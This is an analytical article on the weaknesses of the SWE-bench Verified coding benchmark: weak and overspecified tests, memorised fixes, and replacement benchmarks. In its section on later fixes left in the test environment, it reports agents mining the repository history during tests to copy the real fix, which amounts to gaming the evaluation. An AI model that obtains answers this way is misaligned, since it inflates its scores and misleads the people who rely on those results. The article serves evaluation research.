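One of these patches was for a SymPy issue. A user had created a point with whole-number coordinates while automatic evaluation was off, and SymPy wrongly gave an error saying that imaginary coordinates were not allowed. The human fix corrected the check. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the mistaken error but also allowed points with imaginary coordinates, a case the benchmark's tests did not cover.

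A difference in behaviour is not always a mistake, so Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of 77 patches by hand. They found 22 that were certainly wrong and 4 that were correct. They could not decide about the other 51 because the issues didn't specify what should happen.

Their estimate for all 877 patches works as follows:

1. If 22 in 77 of the 260 differing patches are wrong, that makes about 74.
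2. Another 23 patches failed the full set of project tests, although PatchDiff had found no difference.
3. Together these are 97 patches, or about 11% of the 877.

On this basis, wrong patches had inflated the agents' scores by an average of 6.4 points (the abstract says 6.2). This estimate excludes the undecided cases. If all of those were also wrong, the share of wrong patches would rise to about 31%.

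In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an automated auditor wrote new tests for patches that had passed Verified's tests, and 26.8% of the patches failed a test that the human fix passed, a much higher share than the earlier 11%. The procedure resembles PatchDiff's, and the result is close to PatchDiff's 29.6%. Like that figure, it probably includes many patches that differ from the human fix only on points the issue left open.

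### Adding tests and correcting the leaderboards

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to repair the benchmark as well as measure the problem. Their program used GPT-4o to choose where new tests were needed and write them, then ran those tests on the human fix and on patches that had passed the original tests. Whenever the results differed, two of the researchers read the tests and patches to decide whether the original tests had been too weak.

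They illustrate the problem with a task from seaborn, a library for drawing charts. A function that fits a curve to data had to cope with missing values. In simplified form, a patch from an IBM agent began like this:

```python
xs = drop_missing(data["x"])
ys = drop_missing(data["y"])
if len(xs) != len(ys):
    raise ValueError("lengths differ")
```

The patch drops the missing values from each list separately. The original test had missing values in both lists, so the patch passed. If only x has a missing value, the lists have different lengths and the function stops with an error, the sort of failure the patch was meant to eliminate. The new test covers this case.

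Yu and colleagues found weak tests in 26 of the 500 Verified tasks and 23 of the 300 Lite tasks. Of the 584 patches that had passed the tests for the 26 Verified tasks, 92 were wrong.

They also found a fault in the program that reads the test results. Some Django tests print a description on a second line, and the program read the description as the test's name. Correcting this and similar faults changed the list of required tests for more than half of the tasks in each subset and exposed 79 wrong patches in Verified that had counted as successes. Allowing for overlap, the two repairs together removed 169 successes from Verified and 176 from Lite.

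After these corrections, 11 of the 45 systems on the Verified leaderboard changed rank, as did 18 of the 44 on Lite. Amazon's coding agent had led Verified with 55.0%, ahead of devlo with 54.2%. Amazon's agent lost seven tasks and devlo lost three, which left them tied at 53.6%.

The scores changed little. The 169 patches were spread over 45 systems, so each lost fewer than four tasks on average, or about 0.8 points. Wang and colleagues' estimate of 6.4 points is much larger, partly because it extrapolates from a sample, while Yu and colleagues counted only the patches they had caught. Yu and colleagues' method needed at least one passing patch to compare with the human fix, so it could not examine tasks that no system had solved. But even a small correction can reorder a leaderboard on which neighbouring systems are less than a point apart.

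### Whether maintainers would merge the patches

A patch can work and still be unsuitable for a project. METR had four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, which covered 95 of the 500 Verified tasks, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch or request changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader and instructed them to ignore the lack of new tests, since nobody had asked the models to write any.

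Reviewers differ in their standards, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes as a baseline. The projects had merged all 47 at the time, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with a merge rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the models' merge rates averaged 24.2 points below their benchmark scores, compared with 34.9 points without it. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged as they stood. METR got a similar result with a more lenient standard, which accepted any patch the maintainer judged to be more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

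Only some of these rejections were for faults that better tests could have caught. Maintainers rejected some patches because they did not solve the problem or broke other code, and others for poor code quality, such as ignoring the project's conventions. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was weaker than the Anthropic models.

The 68% baseline rests on 47 patches, so its margin of error is about 13 points either way, and METR did not include this uncertainty in its results. Some maintainers may also have recognised the original fixes. The models had a single attempt, whereas human contributors can usually revise a patch after a review. METR says it found no fundamental limit on what the models could do, and that better prompts might have solved many of the quality problems.

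METR also found weak evidence that the gap was growing. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points and was not statistically significant.

### OpenAI's audit of 138 difficult tasks

Evidence that the tests reject correct fixes comes mainly from tasks that strong models kept failing. For the audit it published in February 2026, OpenAI selected the 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

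OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults:

| Fault | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require details of one particular solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which require features the issue doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The task pylint-4551 has a narrow test. Pylint includes a tool called pyreverse, which draws diagrams of the classes in a program. Python programmers can add type hints to their code, such as `a: str` for a variable that should contain text. A user complained that pyreverse ignored these hints and asked for it to show the types in its diagrams.

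The contributor who fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file starts by importing it:

```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The issue never mentions `get_annotation`, so an agent could read the hints correctly, draw the right diagram and still fail because its code has no function with that name. The import error stops Python before any test in the file runs, so the diagram is never checked. SWE-bench's original filter was supposed to discard tasks whose tests call something that doesn't exist yet, and three reviewers had approved each Verified task, but this task passed both checks.

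The task sympy-18199 has a wide test. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` solves equations of the form

```text
xⁿ ≡ a (mod p)
```

which means that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The user's example was `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`. Since 17 × 17 is divisible by 17, the equation becomes x⁵ ≡ 0 (mod 17), and x = 0 is a solution. The function didn't return it. An agent only has to make the function check whether a is divisible by p and include zero if it is.

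But the real pull request fixed three issues, and the benchmark's task description includes only the one about the missing zero. The pull request also extended the function to composite moduli, which are values of p that are not prime, such as 15. The tests cover all three issues. OpenAI found that models often fixed the missing zero but failed the tests for the other two issues.

METR's maintainers found far fewer valid patches among the failures. They reviewed 31 failed patches from 27 tasks, and the benchmark's tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch on only one task. The two results are compatible because OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had trouble with, while METR's small sample also included weaker models, whose failures were probably more often due to wrong code. METR also applied a higher standard, since a maintainer could reject a working patch for its style.

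### Whether 84% was a ceiling

The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the 500. If nobody can pass those tasks without inside knowledge of the real fix, the highest fair score is 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. When OpenAI published the audit, the best score was 80.9%, so leading systems seemed close to that limit.

Later scores went well past it, up to 97.0% for Claude Opus 5. A system with that score fails only 15 tasks, so it must pass at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones.

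OpenAI called the faulty tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", but the calculation works only if they are all impossible. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that it considered almost impossible. If those tasks are among the 82 faulty ones, they alone raise the possible score to 449 out of 500, or about 90%.

A more general version of the calculation includes g, the share of faulty tasks that a system manages to pass anyway:

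```text
highest score = 83.6% + 16.4% × g
```

When g = 0, this gives the original ceiling, and a score of 97.0% requires g to be at least 0.82. Such a system may remember the real fix from training, which is how OpenAI interpreted GPT-5.2's successes, or it may guess the unstated details from the surrounding code. The later scores therefore show that systems can exceed 84%, but 84% may still be the limit for a system that can do neither.

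Epoch AI had based its lower estimate, that 5 to 10% of tasks were faulty, partly on the fact that maintainers had merged the original fixes. The merges are good evidence that those fixes worked, but little evidence about whether the tests accept other fixes. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### Tests written for one particular change

These faults largely come from how SWE-bench obtained its tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which found similar faults in the later benchmark SWE-bench Pro, explains that contributors write tests to check a specific change, not to define a standard for every valid solution. The pylint contributor could import `get_annotation` because the same pull request created the function. Other contributors could read the code and discuss it, so the function's name didn't need to appear in the issue.

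This origin probably also explains many of the wrong fixes that pass. Contributors tend to test for the mistakes they can imagine making in their own solution. An agent that takes another approach can make different mistakes, as IBM's did when it dropped the missing values from each list separately.

Writing new task descriptions doesn't fully solve the problem. *TestJack* (2026) found that 29 of the 113 task descriptions in DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, left out necessary information, although the benchmark's creators had written and reviewed them.

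Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, measured how often Verified's tests require more than the description specifies. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read only the issue and the tests, then rated on a scale from 1 to 4 whether every correct fix that a competent developer might reasonably write would pass the fail-to-pass tests. A task counted as overspecified if both models gave it a 3 or 4.

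The researchers first tried this method on 206 tasks whose status they knew from earlier human reviews and from agents' results. It caught 89% of the overspecified tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It then flagged 117 tasks in all of Verified, or 23%. Correcting for the two error rates leaves the estimate at about 23%. The method may do worse on borderline tasks, because the 206 were mostly clear cases.

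In one flagged task, a Django form field for choosing dates crashed when someone submitted an extremely large year. The test requires the repaired code to return the exact text "0-0-0", which does not appear in the issue. For other invalid dates, the field already returned the values the user had submitted. An agent that extended this behaviour to large years would stop the crash but fail the test.

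The 30 best submissions on the leaderboard resolved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks tend to be harder, but the gap was more than 50 percentage points even among tasks of similar difficulty.

This doesn't prove that the failed patches were right, so Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen any test requirements that the issue didn't specify. A loosened test had to fail on the original code and pass with both the human fix and the patches that had passed before. Aggarwal and Hu then reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests of flagged tasks, and 61% passed.

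Loosening any test lets more patches through, so the researchers also had the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged. On those tasks, 29% of the patches that had failed the original tests passed the loosened ones. Most of these patches came from five tasks, and the ones the researchers inspected had usually missed a case that the original test was right to check.

In another comparison, the model did not see the judges' explanations and was allowed to leave the tests unchanged. It changed no tests on the unflagged tasks. On the flagged tasks, it loosened tests, and 49% of the failed patches then passed. This supports the flags, but it is not independent evidence, because the model was also one of the two judges.

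If all the patches that passed the loosened tests were correct, each of the 30 leading submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks, and 28 of them would change rank. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as an upper bound. In one case, the loosened tests accepted any full file path that contained the name of the pylint program, when they should have required the program's correct location.

The 117 flagged tasks outnumber OpenAI's 82 partly because OpenAI examined only tasks that o3 had trouble with. An overspecified test rejects few correct fixes if most systems happen to write what it requires. Among the 206 tasks used to check the method, both judges flagged four that at least 90% of the leading submissions had solved. Their tests required details such as an exact error message or a fixed list order, and the agents had usually chosen the same details. This is some evidence that systems can pass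 overspecified tests by following common conventions, although they may also remember the original code.

### How the balance changes as scores rise

For the agents of 2024 and 2025, the two errors may have partly cancelled out. Wang and colleagues estimated that wrong patches had added about 6 points to the scores of three agents. Aggarwal and Hu found that strict tests had cost the typical leading submission at most 45 tasks, or 9 points. The two studies used different systems, so subtracting one figure from the other doesn't give a reliable estimate of the net error.

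A system that scores 97.0% has failed only 15 of 500 tasks, so tests that reject right fixes can have lowered its score by at most 3 points. But any of its 485 passing patches could be wrong. If 11% of them were, as with the earlier agents, that would be about 53 patches. Newer models may make far fewer such mistakes, but if more than about 3% of the passing patches were wrong, the score would be too high even if all 15 failed patches were right.

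## Contamination: models that had seen the answers

Every SWE-bench task is a problem that programmers have already solved in public, so a model may have seen the answer in training. A model that passes a task by remembering the answer gets the same score as one that works it out.

### How an answer reaches a model

Answers probably reach the training data most often through the project's own code. Model developers prefer recent copies of a project because old copies contain outdated functions. A fix that a project merged in 2019 is usually still in its 2024 version, so the training data can include the corrected function even if it leaves out the bug report. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) looked for SWE-bench's answers in The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training models, which ends in September 2023. The collection contained all 12 projects and 78.9%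 of the fixes in the Verified subset.

A model can also learn about a fix from text about the code, such as release notes. OpenAI found an example in the task django-14725, where a user wanted groups of forms that could edit existing records but not create new ones. The tests require an option called `edit_only`, which the user did not explicitly ask for. While solving the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that there was an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django did add it in version 4.1. A model without this knowledge would have had to guess the name, so here contamination made up for an unfair test.

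The benchmark itself is public too. Jimenez and his team released all the tasks, with their fixes and tests, as a single file. A company that trains a model on a broad copy of the internet could include that file by accident.

### Later fixes left in the test environment

An agent can also find an answer during the test. Jimenez and colleagues mirrored each project with its complete history, then reset the files to their state before each fix. The reset doesn't delete later changes from the history, so an agent that lists the whole history can find the real fix and copy it.

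In 2025, people who examined agents' runs on SWE-bench discovered that some agents had found the answers in later changes to the code. *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) also mentions this leak. The benchmark's maintainers had tried to hide later changes, but agents could still reach some of them. The maintainers released new test environments without those changes and said that the leak had affected only a tiny share of runs, mostly by recent models. They based that estimate on a partial search because they had no automatic way to check old runs.

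Cognition had already guarded against this risk when it tested Devin in March 2024, by deleting the later history. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, now goes further in its own tests. It replaces a project's whole history with a single entry and blocks internet access, except to download software packages. Replacing the whole history also removes the older entries, which programmers often use to find out when and why a bug appeared. Cursor therefore prefers tests built from private projects, where agents can use their normal tools.

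Cleaning up the files can repair a leak in the test environment, but no comparable fix works for a model that has already trained on the answers.

### The check in the original paper

Jimenez and colleagues had thought about contamination from the start. They compared each model's results on tasks from before 2023 with its results on later tasks, using prompts that contained the files to change. If the models were remembering later versions of the code, they should have done worse on the newer tasks.

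| Model | Before 2023 | After 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 4.87% | 4.23% |
| SWE-Llama 13B | 3.98% | 3.85% |
| SWE-Llama 7B | 2.95% | 3.46% |
| GPT-4 | 1.96% | 0.0% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 0.49% | 0.77% |

Only GPT-4 showed a clear difference, and the team called the results largely promising.

GPT-4's failure to resolve any of the newer tasks is weak evidence of contamination. The team ran it on only a quarter of the benchmark, where it resolved 10 of 574 tasks. Its 1.96% success rate on tasks from before 2023 implies that about 510 of the 574 were that old and only about 64 were newer. If the ten successes were distributed at random among the 574 tasks, there would be a 30% chance that none of them fell among those 64.

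The other models' results are also weak evidence against contamination. If the same proportion of the full benchmark is from after 2023, Claude 2 attempted about 260 newer tasks. Its true success rate on them could have been between about 2% and 7%, so the check could have missed quite a large effect.

Ofir Press, a member of the SWE-bench team, rejects the claim in the title of *SWE-bench/ProgramBench are based on publicly-available data, so they're invalid* (Press, 2026). He argues that scores start near 0% even though the answers are public. This is a good argument that exposure alone did not let the models of 2023 pass. It is weaker for later models, which can reproduce more of the code.

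### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) tested ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic on a task that should be very hard without inside knowledge. Each model received the project's name and the text of an issue, but no code or list of files, and had to name a file that the real fix had changed. OpenAI's o3 succeeded on 76% of the Verified tasks. On issues from seven other popular Python projects, such as NumPy and pandas, the paper gives a best result of 53%, although its chart shows 56% for Claude 4 Opus.

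Some issues mention the file, so Liang and colleagues also calculated separate results for issues without file paths or import statements. The table shows averages across the ten models, based on results from the paper's charts.

| Source of the issues | All issues | Without paths or imports |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Newer issues from the same 12 projects | 50.0% | 39.0% |
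| Seven other popular projects | 50.4% | 37.4% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised both particular tasks and the 12 projects in general. The averages support the first claim better than the second. If the models had memorised the projects in general, they should have done better on newer issues from them than on issues from other projects, but the results were almost the same. The results could also be similar because some newer issues involve files that the projects added or moved after the models were trained.

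The small gap between Verified and the other SWE-bench tasks is harder to interpret. Liang and colleagues attribute it to the popularity of Verified, which would give models more exposure to its tasks. But OpenAI's reviewers had removed vague issues from Verified, and the file is easier to guess from a clear issue.

In another test, they deleted the functions that the fix had changed and had the models write them again from the issue and the rest of the file. They then measured how many runs of five consecutive tokens also appeared in the real code. Claude 4 Opus had the highest overlap:

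| Source of the issues | Overlap with the real code |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 34.9% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 28.7% |
| Newer issues from the same 12 projects | 18.2% |
| Seven other popular projects | 13.9% |

A repaired function shares much of its code with the faulty one, so a high overlap could come from remembering the old code. Liang and colleagues therefore compared the models' output with both versions. The Claude models' code was closer to the repaired version on Verified tasks, but most models' code was closer to the faulty version on newer issues, as one would expect if they had never seen the fix.

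The last test left out the issue. The models saw only the lines just before each change and had to continue the code. A task counted as compromised if a model reproduced at least one changed block exactly. The share of compromised tasks was lowest for o3-mini, at 11.7%. Among the Claude models, it rose with each newer model, from 12.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus, the highest of any model tested. But many fixes in Verified are only a few lines long, and a good programmer could guess some of them from the code above. Liang and colleagues report no results on other projects for this test, so we can't tell how many matches were guessed rather than remembered.

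### Questioning models about the tasks

OpenAI searched for contamination by using GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each Verified task, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's ID, description, real fix and tests, and 15 turns to get task-specific details out of one of these models. GPT-5 could change its prompts, the other model's general instructions and the opening words of that model's reply.

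After each turn, a judge model rated contamination from none to strong, based on how much new information the answer contained. For the strong cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5's questions had not revealed too much. OpenAI's staff reviewed the published examples.

All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or fixes, but the published examples are not equally convincing:

- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only the ID django-11099 and returned details of the issue, the exact new pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers of the change. It could have learned them from GitHub or from the benchmark, because the ID contains the project's name and the number of the pull request.
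- **GPT-5.2** received the ID django-11451 and part of the issue's title, and named the right file, function and condition. OpenAI called its answer the exact fix, but the model put the condition a few lines too early. There it would reject a user whose login name arrived under another label, such as "email".
- **Claude Opus 4.5** quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy word for word. The real fix deleted those lines. They were part of the old code, so the quotation proves that the model had trained on Astropy but is weaker evidence that it had seen the fix.

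OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 tasks each model could reproduce, but it concluded that progress on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen in training. It stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 because of this and the faulty tests it had found in an audit of 138 tasks. It advised other developers to do the same and to use SWE-bench Pro for now. For future benchmarks, it recommended password-protecting published answers and marking them with canary strings, unique text that lets developers filter the files out of their training data.

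In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common recall was. People split each Verified issue into pieces and revealed them to a model one at a time, from general to specific, along with the task's ID but no code. After each round, they checked whether the model had produced anything specific to the task that was not yet in the prompt. Every model did so on more than 65% of the tasks, and produced lines of the fix or details of the tests on more than 18%. The 65% includes tasks on which a model only named the right file or function, and some of those names were probably guesses.

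Showing that a model can recall a fix when questioned doesn't prove that it relies on recall when it solves the task. Song looked for signs of such reliance by having Claude Opus 4.6 solve nine tasks five times each, in separate sessions, on the assumption that a model would repeat a memorised fix exactly but vary one it had worked out. For the two Django tasks in OpenAI's examples, the five patches for each were identical and came without any analysis. For the Astropy task, the model analysed the problem each time and wrote different fixes.

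Nine tasks are too few to estimate how common either pattern is. Identical answers are also an imperfect sign of recall, since both Django fixes are very short and leave little room for variation. On another Astropy task, the model gave almost the same answer five times, but that answer did not resemble the real fix.

### How much scores fall without the suspected tasks

Wu and colleagues estimated which fixes had been in a model's training data and recalculated its scores without the corresponding tasks, rather than looking for signs of memorised fixes in its answers.

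Earlier methods tested for contamination by measuring how well a model predicted text, because models predict text from their training data more accurately. These methods need the probability of each token, which is unavailable for most commercial models. Wu and colleagues tried four of the methods on open models with known training data, and the methods did little better than chance at identifying the fixes. A fix may change a single word, which hardly affects the overall probability.

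Their own method, BenchChecker, has two stages. The first tests whether a model trained on the project at all:

1. A program searches the project for rare words that appear repeatedly in similar places and are hard to guess from the preceding code.
2. It gives the model the preceding code many times and counts a hit if any of the answers contains the missing word.
3. It calculates how likely that many hits would be if the model had never seen the project.

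If P₀ is the chance of a hit on an unfamiliar project, the probability of at least k hits in n queries is

```text
p = Σ C(n, i) · P₀^i · (1 − P₀)^(n − i),   for i from k to n
```

For Python, the best value of P₀ in their trials was about 0.08. With 50 queries, luck alone would produce four hits on average. It would produce ten or more only about 0.6% of the time, so ten hits would be strong evidence that the project was in the training data.

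The second stage, which doesn't use the model, checks whether the fix was still in the project's code when the model's training data ended. If the code had changed too much for a clear match, the program puts the later version of those lines into the old project and runs the task's tests. On StarCoder2, an open model trained on The Stack v2, the two stages together identified 97.9% of the Verified fixes that were in the training data and wrongly flagged 9% of the others.

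Wu and colleagues then applied the method to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as of October 2025. It flagged about two thirds of the tasks for the leading systems, leaving between 149 and 174 tasks. The table shows the smallest and largest falls among the top ten systems, along with the best results for GPT-5 and GPT-4.

| Agent and model | All 500 tasks | Without flagged tasks | Relative change |
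|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed | 78.8% | 74.7% | −5.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 71.8% | 64.4% | −10.3% |
| OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet | 70.4% | 62.1% | −11.8% |
| Best agent with GPT-4 | 22.4% | 12.9% | −42.5% |

Each score fell partly because the tasks were harder. Tasks of one to four hours make up 8% of Verified but 14% of the 174 unflagged tasks, perhaps because a large fix is less likely to survive later changes to the code. If OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet had kept the same success rate at each estimated task length, the harder mix alone would have lowered its score from 70.4% to 67.3%, more than a third of the fall.

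Wu and colleagues also found that the effect was larger on harder tasks. On tasks of one to four hours, the scores of all the top ten systems fell by at least 20% in relative terms, compared with at most 3.4% on tasks of 15 minutes to an hour. The larger falls come from very few tasks. OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet resolved 14 of the 42 longer tasks and 6 of the 25 unflagged ones. At an unchanged rate, it would have resolved about two more of those 25. The other nine systems had similar shortfalls, but most of the ten use models from the Claude 4 family, so their results are not independent confirmation.

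BenchChecker can also underestimate contamination, because it does not detect fixes that a model saw only in release notes, discussions, or older copies of the code.

The effect was much smaller for newer models, falling from 42.5% for GPT-4 to between 5% and 10% for the best systems built on models from mid-2025. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that newer models are better at solving unfamiliar problems, and that the leaderboard still showed real progress. Some of the decline is unavoidable, because a system that resolves almost every task can't do much better on the flagged ones than on the rest. But exposure alone can't explain why the newer systems also resolved most of the unflagged tasks. All of the top ten resolved 61 tasks whose fixes BenchChecker had not found in the training data, although about a third of those issues contained a hint about the solution.

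Having seen the fix in training did not guarantee success either. All ten systems failed on 30 tasks whose fixes had probably been in the training data. The usual reason, in 16 of these cases, was that the agent looked for the bug in the wrong place.

### Knowing the answer and knowing the project

Two replies weaken the case against the benchmark. A model may be able to recite a fix that it could also have worked out, so counting the fixes it can recite does not measure how much of its score depends on recall. These studies also partly detect knowledge of the project, which is a real skill. An engineer who has worked on Django for years can name the file that handles usernames, and someone using an AI system to work on Django benefits if the system can too.

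Both replies are reasonable, but the second applies only to well-known projects. Epoch AI points out that contamination raises doubts about whether the results carry over to private code.

Chen, Yang and colleagues tried to measure this by disguising the projects. Their program consistently renames a project's files, classes and functions, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. It changes the names in the agent's commands back to the originals before running them, so the software behaves as before. The team also reworded the issue, reordered functions in the relevant files and rewrote the code around the bug without fixing it. They kept a changed version of the code only if the bug was still there and everything else still worked.

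| Model | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |

Gemini's scores are for the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of recall, which may explain why its score fell the most. For the three other models, the team also tested each change separately. New names lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewriting the code around the bug lowered them by 1.2 to 2.8. If the models had mainly been copying memorised fixes, the rewriting might have been expected to matter more. The original names seem to have helped the models navigate the projects. In one Django task, an agent needed 37 actions in the original project and 217 in the disguised one, but submitted the same fix.

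The disguise might have made the tasks harder, since a programmer can learn less about what code does from a name like `LedgerSuite`. To check this, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 issues from another benchmark, SWE-rebench, all dating from after the model's release. It resolved 19 of them (17.27%) with the disguise and 19 without it. A loss in the same proportion as on Verified would have been only four or five tasks, so random variation could have masked it. The number of actions is better evidence, because the disguise increased it by 76% on Verified but by only 8% on the newer issues.

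This still doesn't separate knowing the answer from knowing the project, because SWE-rebench has its own mix of projects. A clean comparison would use old and new issues from the same 12 projects, each in original and disguised form. Let O and O′ be a model's scores on the old issues before and after the disguise, and N and N′ its scores on issues from after its training. Then

```text
benefit of knowing the project     = N − N′
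benefit of having seen the answers = (O − O′) − (N − N′)
```

Less meaningful names would make the first figure too high, but their effect should largely cancel out in the second.

The main obstacle is that there are too few new issues. Liang and colleagues collected 217 newer issues from the 12 projects. With those and the 500 Verified tasks, the second figure would have a margin of error of up to about 11 points either way for a model that scores around 50%. That is nearly as large as the biggest drop Chen and colleagues measured. The margin would be smaller in practice because each task appears in both forms. Without that reduction, narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 1,500 old and 1,500 new issues.

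## 2025 and 2026: Replacement benchmarks and their own faults

From 2025 on, researchers built replacements for SWE-bench Verified because models could memorise its answers, it graded solutions only by running tests, and its tasks were much shorter and tidier than ordinary programming work. OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro, the most widely adopted replacement, less than ten months after the benchmark's release.

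### Benchmarks that keep adding issues

A model can't have trained on an issue filed after its training ended, so two benchmarks from May 2025, SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench, continuously collect new issues.

SWE-bench-Live started with 1,319 tasks from 93 Python repositories, according to the survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025). The original SWE-bench team had needed ten weeks to build working environments, too slow for regular updates. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) describes an agent called RepoLaunch that builds the environments automatically and checks each issue and its fix by running the tests. Systems did worse on SWE-bench-Live than on fixed benchmarks, especially when the fix changed several files or the codebase was large. Less contamination may explain part of the difference, but the new projects may also be harder.

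*SWE-rebench* (2025) also standardises the runs. Its team tests every model itself, with the same simple ReAct-style scaffold, the same prompts and, where the model allows it, a 128,000-token context window. The results are therefore easier to compare than those on a leaderboard where each developer chooses its own scaffold. The team does not use some models' built-in tool-calling features, so its scores may understate how well those models work in their developers' own products. *SWE-rebench V2* (February 2026) extended the collection beyond Python.

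Continuous updates make scores from different months hard to compare. If a new model scores higher in June than an older one did in January, the June tasks may be easier, and the only way to check is to rerun the older model. SWE-bench-Live therefore also has a fixed Lite set of 300 tasks, which *DARE* (2026) used because other researchers could reproduce the results. But as a fixed set ages, later models may train on its answers. Automatic checks also can't show whether the tests accept other correct fixes.

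### How Scale AI built SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, released SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, divided into three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Projects | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source | Tasks and results public |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 open-source | Private, for later checks |
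| Commercial | 276 | 18 from start-ups | Tasks private, results public |

The open-source projects all have copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version of the code to release it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this legal risk to discourage companies from training commercial models on the code. Scale AI bought private code from start-ups for the commercial set.

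The licences were at best a partial barrier. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) points out that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it added a note about evidence of memorisation to the model's SWE-Bench Pro score. Anthropic disclosed that its own checks had flagged some of the benchmark's tasks. A licence also can't stop an agent from downloading the answer during the test.

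SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are much larger than Verified's. The average reference solution changes 107.4 lines in 4.1 files, and every solution changes at least 10 lines. By the team's count, 161 of the 500 Verified tasks need only one or two lines changed. SWE-Bench Pro covers Go, JavaScript and TypeScript as well as Python, and no project supplies more than 100 tasks, so a system can't do well just by knowing Django.

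To make the tests fairer, people rewrote each task description and added a list of requirements. Where the tests call new functions or classes by name, the description also gives those names. One task is to add Google Books as a back-up source of book data for Open Library, the Internet Archive's online catalogue of books. Its requirements specify that the new function must be called `stage_from_google_books`. A similar note would have fixed the Verified task whose tests import `get_annotation`.

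When the team removed the added requirements and names, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the fall to tests that reject valid alternatives. Agents may also have misunderstood what the user wanted without the requirements, which describe the expected behaviour in detail.

### The first scores

The team ran every model in SWE-agent. The table gives the team's results from autumn 2025, including a separate set of runs that stopped after 50 turns or $2.

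| Model | Public set | Public set, 50 turns and $2 | Commercial set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.6% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7% | 17.6% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 41.8% | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | – | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | 22.7% | 17.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4's score differed by 25 points between the two sets of runs on the same public tasks, so the spending limit probably had a large effect. The agent's tools also mattered. At high effort, 72.8% of GPT-5's failed runs ended without a submitted patch, and GPT-5 itself, acting as the judge, attributed nearly all of these to incorrect tool use.

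Scores were lower on the commercial set, as one would expect if the public projects were in the models' training data. The size of the gap is uncertain because the table of commercial results does not list a spending limit. For GPT-5 at high effort, the gap is 10 points if the limit applied and 26 if it did not. The start-ups' code may also have been harder to work on for reasons unrelated to training.

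### From 23.3% to 80.3%

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro until better tests were available. It acknowledged that Pro "is not perfect", but its contamination probe had found fewer and milder cases on Pro than on Verified, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word.

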